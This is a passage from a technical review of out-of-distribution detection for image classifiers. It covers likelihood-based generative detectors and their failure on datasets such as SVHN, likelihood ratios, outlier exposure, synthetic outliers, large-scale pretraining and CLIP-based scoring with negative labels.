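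A detector's data requirements can matter as much as its score. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) sorts detectors by these requirements, because someone who has downloaded a model may have neither its training data nor any OOD images for tuning. The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score (with T = 1) need neither. The Mahalanobis detectors require a pass through labelled training data, after which the user can delete the images and keep only the means and covariance. A nearest-neighbour detector needs the stored training features for as long as it is in use.

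Researchers usually tune constants such as α, k and ReAct's ceiling on a small set of reserved OOD images, which weakens the claim that post-hoc detectors need no OOD examples. In Zhang and colleagues' suite, these are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. Kim and Yoon used such images to choose a different α for each of their three networks. They also tried replacing the weighted sum with a ratio of the distance to the variance, which needs no α. On ResNet-50 the ratio did about as well, with an AUROC of 88.4% against 88.2% for the weighted sum. Lee and Kang use a similar ratio, called VarRatio, as a reference point for measuring how much other detectors gain from tuning on OOD data.

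## The view that detection means modelling the distribution of images

A classifier learns which class an image belongs to, but not how common such images are. According to the second view of OOD detection, a detector should measure how common an image is. If an OOD image is one that the training source would hardly ever produce, the direct approach is to estimate the probability of every possible image and flag those with low probability. Christopher Bishop suggested this for neural networks in 1994.

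The approach needs no class labels and no OOD examples. It also doesn't rely on whichever features separate cats from dogs, since the model has to account for the whole image. Because probabilities must add up to one, a model can only make the training images more probable by making other images less probable.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) supports this view with a proof that no score beats the likelihood if OOD data are spread uniformly over the input space. The best score for telling two distributions apart is the ratio of their densities, and when the OOD density is the same for every image, that ratio depends only on the likelihood. But nearly every image drawn uniformly from pixel space looks like television static, so in that space the proof covers noise and not photographs of unfamiliar objects.

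### How generative models score an image

A *generative model* learns a distribution over images, usually to produce new ones. The value it assigns to an image is the image's *likelihood*. For continuous data, this is a density, or probability per unit of volume. Four families of model compute or bound it in different ways.

*Autoregressive models*, such as PixelCNN, treat the image as a sequence and predict each pixel value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of these predictions:

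log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_(d−1))

*Normalising flows*, such as Glow and RealNVP, use a reversible function f to turn the image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts f so that these lists resemble samples from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the *volume term*, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles the volume of a small region around x and the Gaussian density at f(x) is 0.1, the density at x is 0.2.

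Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to training images. A weighted sum of their errors over all noise levels gives an upper bound on −log p(x), so small errors guarantee a high likelihood, but an image with large errors may also have a high likelihood. Variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, also give a bound on the likelihood. Diffusion models can also compute an exact likelihood by solving a differential equation, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that this likelihood has the same limitations for OOD detection as other likelihoods.

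Papers usually report likelihoods in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image.

### House numbers that score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether likelihoods are lower for out-of-distribution images, as this view implies. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, then scored test images from the same dataset and from a different one.

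| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits per dimension | 2.389 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits per dimension | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits. On average, then, the model assigned an image of a house number roughly 2^3300 times the density of a new photograph from its training source.

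The whole range of SVHN scores had shifted upwards, so the result wasn't due to a few odd images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and with Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

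*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 9.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a newer PixelCNN. Reversing the score would raise this to 90.5%, but the reversal wouldn't work in general. It would fail for the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN, which did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

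### Why plain images score so highly

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihoods, since it was much larger for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. They built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and SVHN still scored higher. Their approximate analysis of that version showed that if two datasets have the same average image, the one whose pixel values vary less gets the higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. SVHN has roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle of the range, will raise its likelihood, and this happened for both datasets.

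Ren and colleagues looked at which pixels contribute most to an image's likelihood. On FashionMNIST, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black background pixels. A pixel surrounded by black is easy to predict, so an image with a large empty background gets a high likelihood regardless of what it shows.

They correct for this by subtracting the background's contribution. They train a second model with the same architecture on damaged copies of the training images, made by replacing pixel values at random (10–20% usually works well). This destroys the objects but keeps the general background statistics. The detection score is the log of the *likelihood ratio*, log p(x) − log p_background(x). Suppose a picture of a shirt gets a log-likelihood of −2,000 from the main model and −2,300 from the background model, while a digit gets −1,200 and −1,210. The shirt then scores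 300 and the digit 10, even though the digit has the higher likelihood under the main model.

This raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 9% to over 99% for clothing against digits. On bacterial DNA sequences, it raised the AUROC for detecting newly discovered classes from 63% to 76%.

Serrà and colleagues describe the method's drawbacks in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). It requires an extra model and two extra settings, and both models must capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues also chose the settings using stand-in OOD images, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. *Resultant* (2024) raises a more basic objection. If success is measured by the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, the ratio improves on plain likelihood only if the background model assigns higher likelihood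 to the OOD images than to the ID ones. This condition holds for house numbers and digits. If the OOD images had busier backgrounds than the training images, subtracting the background score could make detection worse.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traced the problem to how flows process an image. Each layer of a flow like RealNVP leaves some "visible" pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the other, "hidden" pixels. Larger scales raise the volume term, but they also push the result away from the centre of the Gaussian unless the shift first cancels most of the pixel's value. A flow therefore gives a high likelihood whenever its layers can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which predict it well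 in almost any image, so a flow trained only on clothing could fill in a handwritten digit.

Hiding half of the image at a time didn't fully solve this, because earlier layers encoded information about one half in the other and later layers decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues then tried an arrangement in which information has to pass through three layers before returning to its own part of the image. They also narrowed the networks that compute the shifts and scales. Both changes led the model trained on FashionMNIST to assign higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits. But a model trained on celebrity faces still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces.

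Better training alone won't necessarily remove the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model and any finite set of OOD images, another distribution exists that gives the training images exactly the same likelihood and the OOD images an arbitrarily high one. Both distributions score the same on the training objective, so the architecture determines which one is learned. The flows could separate the datasets when the researchers trained them to give one a high likelihood and another a low one.

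The most effective change was to model features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet. The AUROC was close to 100% for flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers, but only 73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which is lower than the likelihood ratio achieved on raw pixels. Järve and colleagues have since trained a diffusion model on ResNet-18 features for the same purpose. Modelling features brings the second view closer to the first, whose Mahalanobis distance already amounts to a Gaussian density on a classifier's features.

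### High density with little probability

Another explanation starts from the difference between density and probability. In high dimensions, a distribution may almost never produce samples near its point of highest density.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, shows how large the difference is. At distance r from the origin, the log density is a constant minus r²/2, so it is highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that each average 1, so samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the origin, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The log density at that distance is 3,072/2 = 1,536 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) lower than at the origin.

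No samples appear near the origin because there is so little volume there. Halving the radius from 55 raises the density by a factor of e^1152, but it shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of 2^3071, or about e^2129. A sample is therefore about e^977 times less likely to land in the inner shell.

A *typicality test* uses this fact by flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a group of N images, it accepts them if

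| H + (1/N) Σ_n log p(x_n) | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy of the distribution, the average of −log p(x) over its samples, and ε is a small tolerance. The test rejects the origin of the Gaussian, whose log density is 1,536 nats above the average.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test can't detect OOD images whose likelihoods fall in the same range as those of the ID images. For example, the Glow model trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet ones. Testing a large group of images at once makes small differences easier to detect, but it assumes that the group is all ID or all OOD, which is seldom realistic.

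Li and colleagues object that whether a point is "typical" depends on which property one measures. For example, a point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at the typical distance from the origin of the Gaussian, but its average coordinate is about 55 standard deviations from the expected 0. The origin itself has the expected average, but its distance of 0 is far from typical. One can defend the likelihood as the natural property to test, but the test then has the same weaknesses as the likelihood.

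*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) addresses why models give simple OOD images high likelihoods but never generate them. It uses *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change and remain plausible under the model. A simple image has few such directions, so the region of high density around it is extremely thin. If that region has a million times the density of another but only a billionth of its volume, it holds a thousandth as much probability, and the model is that much less likely to generate an image from it.

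Their detector therefore applies two thresholds. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. They report that this clearly outperformed likelihood alone. The estimator they used for diffusion models gives very different dimensions from older estimators, and they suggest that the method works anyway because only the ranking of images matters. The second threshold seems to depend on OOD images being simpler than the training images, so an unfamiliar photograph with as much detail as the training images could pass both.

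### What a perfect density model would leave open

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even an exact density model might not detect OOD images, because density depends on the units in which we record the data. All the explanations above leave open the possibility that a good enough model, used in the right way, would detect them.

Suppose the brightness x of a pixel is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Someone could store x, its square root (close to what cameras often do) or its square. Each version contains the same information but has a different probability density.

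| Stored value | Density of a dark pixel, x = 0.01 | Density of a bright pixel, x = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| √x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 50 | 0.62 |

Two pixel values can have equal density when one is 81 times as bright as the other. If we store their square roots instead, the dark pixel has one ninth the density of the bright one, and if we store their squares, the bright pixel has 1/81 the density of the dark one. In general, a change of coordinates f divides the density at x by |det ∂f/∂x|, the same factor that appears in the likelihood of a normalizing flow.

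Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density equal everywhere. The density score then can't separate any two points, and the typicality test accepts all of them. Another change can give each point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a similar case, in which the transformed anomalies end up where the ordinary data are dense.

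Although nobody stores photographs in such contrived coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary pixel values are arbitrary too, and they construct a failure using only these values. Almost all the pixels in their image are nearly black, and about one in a thousand is white. The black shades span a range of colours a thousand times as large as the white shades do, so black and white have the same density. A density detector does not flag the white pixels, which stand out to any viewer, but does flag a few pixels of one particular dark grey.

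Other researchers instead attribute the SVHN result to errors in the models. If CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number a density of zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. This answer seems weak here, since with slight noise a perfect model would still give house numbers a minute density, lower than that of CIFAR-10 photographs. Model errors probably do explain much of the result. The argument from coordinates matters more where OOD images resemble images that the training source could occasionally produce.

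Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But using a ratio requires specifying a second distribution, which means guessing what anomalies look like.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through Bayes' rule. The odds that an image x is OOD are

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

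A generative model of the training data estimates only p(x | ID). The odds that x is OOD also depend on how common x is among OOD images, which the training data contain no information about.

In one example, ID values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD values a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives −3 and 3 the same density, although −3 almost certainly came from the ID source and 3 probably didn't. This model achieves an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, gives smaller values higher density and achieves 92%, the best possible AUROC for this example.

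How much detail to model is also a choice. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures every breed gives any dog a hundredth of the likelihood it gives any cat, which makes dogs seem more out-of-distribution. A detector meant to find other animals should ignore breeds, but the likelihood alone provides no basis for ignoring them.

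They then checked whether better generative models make better detectors. Using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The likelihood of ID test data fell, but detection of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes in a larger version of ImageNet, steadily improved. This comparison may be weak evidence about good density models, since Müller and Hein found that the features of some networks fit the Gaussian assumption badly. But the researchers saw a similar conflict in pixel space. Among RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with the lowest likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood kept improving.

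*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) defends the likelihood ratio as the principled method and treats plain density as the special case in which the OOD distribution is uniform. It proposes stating explicitly which distribution stands in for OOD images, and reports that a large collection of varied photographs worked better as the stand-in than altered copies of the training images.

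### Diffusion models as detectors

Most of the early evidence came from flows and PixelCNNs, which generate much poorer images than today's diffusion models. Li and colleagues therefore tested the Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its denoising loss as the score. This score worked reasonably well on the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. It had evidently learned to denoise images in general, much as the flows had learned to predict neighbouring pixels in general.

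Many diffusion detectors use this reconstruction error directly. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, acknowledge that such models may reconstruct OOD images as well as ID ones or even better. They combine the error with a measure of how sensitive the denoising network's internal features are, which they find remains informative when the error is misleading. DUO requires no labels or further training. From their own comparisons, they report an average AUROC about six points above the strongest competing methods and the best results so far on near-OOD and high-resolution benchmarks. *EigenScore* (2025) also goes beyond reconstruction, using covariance in diffusion models. Speed is another reason to look beyond reconstruction. Reconstructing an image can take many denoising steps, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* describes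 as a practical obstacle to real-time use in clinics.

Likelihood itself has had some success in a different task, detecting prediction errors instead of novel inputs. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and a scientific model's prediction for it. Over 500 epochs of training, this likelihood became an increasingly good guide to the size of the prediction error, so in this task a better-trained density model did make a better detector.

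## The view that the model must learn from data outside its classes

A likelihood ratio needs a second distribution to compare with the training data, and the training data can't supply it. The third view of OOD detection is that classifiers also need data from outside their classes. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane, so it has to learn that from other data.

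Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. No post-hoc score can distinguish two images that have the same features.

Researchers have brought in outside data mainly by adding outlier images while training the classifier or by starting from a network pretrained on a much larger collection.

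### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier on its usual images together with a large set of unrelated ones, and teach it to be maximally unsure about the second group. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

E_ID[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) ]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over training images x with correct class y. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term, averaged over the outliers x′, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform. It reaches its minimum, log K, when every class gets 1/K. The constant λ weights the second term, and Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images.

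The pet classifier classified the aeroplane as a dog, with logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Its probabilities are 5% and 95%, so the second term is 1.55, compared with a minimum of 0.69. A training step on this image raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit by equal amounts. If both reached 2.5, the maximum softmax probability would fall from 95% to its minimum of 50%. The outliers don't need labels, since they all have the same target.

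The method is only useful if the model also detects kinds of outlier it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after they removed any that also appeared in CIFAR. They fine-tuned already trained networks for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and scored images by the maximum softmax probability.

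| ID dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Some of the transfer was surprisingly broad. A house-number classifier exposed to ordinary photographs became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 of the tiny images worked nearly as well as the larger sample that Hendrycks and colleagues normally used. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with outliers from thirty. Adding more classes barely helped. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly improved detection. Concentrating on the most difficult outliers improved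 detection of the hardest OOD images but slightly worsened detection of noise.

Outliers can also help density models. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 showed the familiar failure: it usually rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images, giving an AUROC of 16%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that penalised it unless outliers were less likely than training images by a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 76%. This was still below the 92% that the plain softmax score of their CIFAR-10 classifier reached on the same task without any outliers.

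### A class for everything else

A softmax divides all its probability among the known classes, so another option is to add a "none of these" class and label the outliers with it. Shafaei and colleagues considered this hopeless in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure improves classifiers with such a class, but that these classifiers still detect out-of-distribution inputs less well than classifiers trained to give outliers uniform probabilities.

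Li and colleagues tested an added "none of these" class on a ResNet-18 with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines. They trained this class on cups and skyscrapers and used the other CIFAR-100 classes as test outliers. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an added class works only when the test outliers are very similar to the training ones.

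Two outlier classes are very few, and the results of Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that thirty would have worked considerably better. Still, the test shows that the network learns from an added class whatever boundary separates porcupines from cups, a task that doesn't require it to separate porcupines from hamsters. A broad collection of outliers makes such gaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Li and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a case where the unfamiliar objects are different every time, so no one can choose representative examples beforehand.

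If the outliers used in training match those in the test, very few are needed. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100, then trained one new layer on its features to recognise 110 classes, the 100 from CIFAR-100 and the ten from CIFAR-10. They scored each image by the total probability of the 100 known classes. The AUROC was 98.7% with one example image from each CIFAR-10 class and 99.5% with ten per class.

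Those examples came from the same classes that the detector then had to find, so the figures measure performance when a developer already knows what kinds of outliers will appear. This does happen in practice. Fort and colleagues mention systems that are continually retrained, where a team can add each outlier it discovers to the training data and catch similar ones later.

### Synthetic outliers

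Collecting outliers takes work and may miss the cases that matter, so some researchers generate outliers instead. Early attempts did poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tested a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. An earlier method had trained a GAN to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the GAN raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

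VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) works with features instead of pixels. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes VOS as estimating the distribution of each class's features and sampling outliers from the regions where that class is unlikely. VOS models each class as a Gaussian, as the Mahalanobis distance does. In the pet classifier, it would sample points at the edges of the cat and dog feature distributions and train the network to treat them as unfamiliar. Later methods sample without assuming a Gaussian, or mix rotated copies of the training images.

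*BootOOD* (2025) also makes outlier features from ID data alone. It avoids collected outliers because even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD task, and because a classifier that has to accommodate many kinds of outlier may become less accurate on its own classes.

Methods like these tighten the boundary around the known classes, but they don't address the argument for the third view. If the network gives an aeroplane the same features as a typical dog, the aeroplane lies in the middle of the dog cluster, and outliers sampled at the cluster's edge won't help the model detect it. The model still needs another source of information to separate the two.

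Image generators can supply data from outside the classifier's classes, because they have learned from far more than its training set. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites DREAM-OOD, which uses a diffusion model to turn points in a latent space into photorealistic outliers. The paper also describes two methods that start from real outliers. MixOE blends their pixels with those of training images, and DivOE alters them with adversarial perturbations to make them more varied.

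### What outlier exposure costs

Outlier exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, some of which may resemble images it should recognise. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outliers from TIN-597, a set of small photographs from other classes. Exposure improved the detection of most datasets with new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, which included photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other datasets and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur.

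The choice of outliers may explain part of this loss. If all the outliers come from one source and all the training images from another, the network can reduce its training loss by learning to recognise the source. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that detectors trained on auxiliary data tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets in this way. A dog photographed in the style of the outliers would then look like an outlier. Some methods therefore cluster a mixed, unlabelled collection of images and pick out those that belong to known classes, so that the network also trains on familiar objects in the other style.

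Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell significantly, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ so that any loss would be negligible. Li and colleagues trained with outliers for all 100 epochs, while Hendrycks and colleagues only fine-tuned with them for ten. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.5%, so the loss on ordinary images seems avoidable. The accuracies they compare are for ordinary test images, so they don't show whether a short fine-tuning also avoids the loss under covariate shift.

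How serious the loss is depends on what the classifier should do with a shifted image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the system should discard its prediction when a covariate shift makes the image unusable for the task. This argument supports rejecting badly damaged images, but a classifier that fails on a recognisable dog from another dataset has become less useful.

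Another difficulty is that outlier exposure can fail at larger scale. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that it almost solved the usual CIFAR-10 benchmarks, raising the softmax score's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%. They then trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and on several datasets of closely related classes, such as species of birds, using the maximum logit as the score and counting both new classes and covariate shifts as OOD. The average AUROC was 82.7% with ordinary training, 78.9% with exposure to photographs of scenes, and in the low 70s with exposure to YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million varied web photographs.

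Individual results varied around the average. For new classes in ImageNet, the scene photographs helped slightly, raising AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier set. For new species of birds, they lowered it from 88.3% to 79.2%. This fits the argument in *BootOOD*, since pictures of kitchens and beaches contain no information about the plumage that distinguishes species. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success on CIFAR-10 largely to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers, which they measured by distance in feature space. They add that it is hard to find outliers that cover the range of shifts a large-scale classifier could encounter.

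### A stronger version from 2026

Shen and colleagues argue that most outlier exposure methods adjust the logits when they should adjust the features, which carry more information. Their method, RecOE, uses principal subspaces and residuals, as ViM does, but learns one subspace for ID features and another for outlier features. It retrains the network at the same time so that each group of features fits its own subspace well and the other's badly.

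The detection score is the squared residual in the outlier subspace minus the squared residual in the ID subspace. If an image's squared residuals are 0.6 in the outlier subspace and 0.1 in the ID subspace, its score is 0.5, which suggests the image is ID. Like a likelihood ratio, the score compares how well two descriptions fit the image.

The table gives AUROC first and FPR95 second, averaged over several OOD datasets. VPC is a recent outlier-exposure method that compares features with fixed geometric reference points.

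| Detector | Trained on outliers? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 90.6 / 52.2 | 76.7 / 75.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 95.9 / 19.6 | 88.1 / 49.5 |
| Standard outlier exposure | Yes | 97.5 / 13.8 | 81.6 / 61.9 |
| VPC | Yes | 96.5 / 15.1 | 84.7 / 56.5 |
| RecOE | Yes | 98.7 / 4.4 | 91.1 / 36.3 |

On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers, beat all eight of the earlier outlier-exposure methods that Shen and colleagues tested. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about scale. Only RecOE did better than Mahalanobis++, and its advantage came from near-OOD images, where it reached an AUROC of 88.5% against 81.5%. On far-OOD images it was about a point worse.

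Much of the improvement depends on retraining the network. When Shen and colleagues froze it and learned only the two subspaces, the AUROC on ImageNet was 88.2%, about the same as for Mahalanobis++. Describing the outliers separately added only a little, since a version with only the ID subspace reached 90.6%.

RecOE also seemed to raise ImageNet accuracy from 68.7% to 75.7%, but this is little evidence that the outliers helped. Standard outlier exposure produced a similar rise, and retraining only the last layer on ImageNet's own labels gave 71.1%, so the original network was probably not fully trained.

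The near-OOD result also calls for caution because the training outliers came from ImageNet-21K-P, a subset of the larger ImageNet, and common near-OOD test images such as those in SSB-hard come from the same collection. Shen and colleagues also tested less varied outliers, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 800 others as the source of outliers. RecOE then had a lower AUROC than standard outlier exposure (80.8% against 85.8%) but a better FPR95 (64% against 69%). RecOE therefore shows that outlier exposure can work on ImageNet, but its performance still depends on the choice of outliers.

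### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining removes the need to choose outliers for each task. A network pretrained to distinguish thousands of kinds of object may keep some of that knowledge after fine-tuning on a smaller set of classes. For example, if a network learned to recognise aeroplanes before being fine-tuned on pets, its features may still separate aeroplanes from pets.

This approach became prominent in 2021 with a result from Fort and colleagues. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was then a standard near-OOD test, and the best AUROC on it was about 85%. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet with roughly 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The AUROC rose to 96% with the Mahalanobis distance and reached 92% even with the plain softmax score. The researchers also sorted random images by eye and estimated human performance at 96%.

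The architecture mattered as well as the data. A ResNet-50 variant pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached just 82%, and a much larger ResNet reached 90%. MLP-Mixer, which is neither a ResNet nor a transformer, reached 95%.

The labels used in pretraining also mattered. Fort and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained without labels to one pretrained with them, and stopped fine-tuning the second early so that both were about 89% accurate on CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 93% with pretraining labels and 89% without. A possible reason is that ImageNet-21K has categories for cars, ships, frogs and the other objects in CIFAR-10, so the network had already learned to classify the supposedly unfamiliar objects.

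Newer networks with much more pretraining still accept many near-OOD images. Li and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet-OOD images that the softmax score accepts at the usual threshold. It was 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, 69% for a large transformer pretrained to match images with text, and 56% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained on web-scale data without labels. The researchers agree that pretraining generally improves detection, but even in the largest network, some OOD images had features indistinguishable from those of ID images.

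### Comparing images with words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, makes it possible to describe outside classes in words. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet so that an image and its caption would get similar lists. To use CLIP as a classifier without further training on the classes, one encodes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's.

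*Maximum concept matching* computes a detection score by dividing the similarities by a temperature, applying the softmax across the class names, and taking the largest result. The example below uses invented similarities for a classifier of cats and dogs, and includes a third word for later use.

| Image | "cat" | "dog" | "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

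With a temperature of 0.01 and only the two class names, the dog scores 99.99% and the aeroplane 88%. The dog correctly scores higher, but the score is still a softmax over the known classes, so no probability can go to "neither".

*Negative labels* are extra words that can take softmax probability away from the class names. The method selects many words from a large vocabulary that differ from the class names, and scores an image by the total probability of the class names. With "ship" added, the dog still scores almost 100%, but the aeroplane drops to 5%. The added words did not need to include "aeroplane", because a word for something vaguely similar was enough. The method is probably weaker on near-OOD images. The words that best describe a wolf are close to "dog", so the selection tends to exclude them.

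Fort and colleagues had already shown how much the right words help, by giving CLIP the names of the OOD classes.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.9% | 99.95% |

For SVHN, the only added word was "number". The first two rows end at the same figure because, once CLIP has both lists of class names, they are the same task with the in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes swapped. CLIP sorts each image into one list or the other, which is ordinary classification. The 69.5% is closer to what CLIP could do without the names of the out-of-distribution classes.

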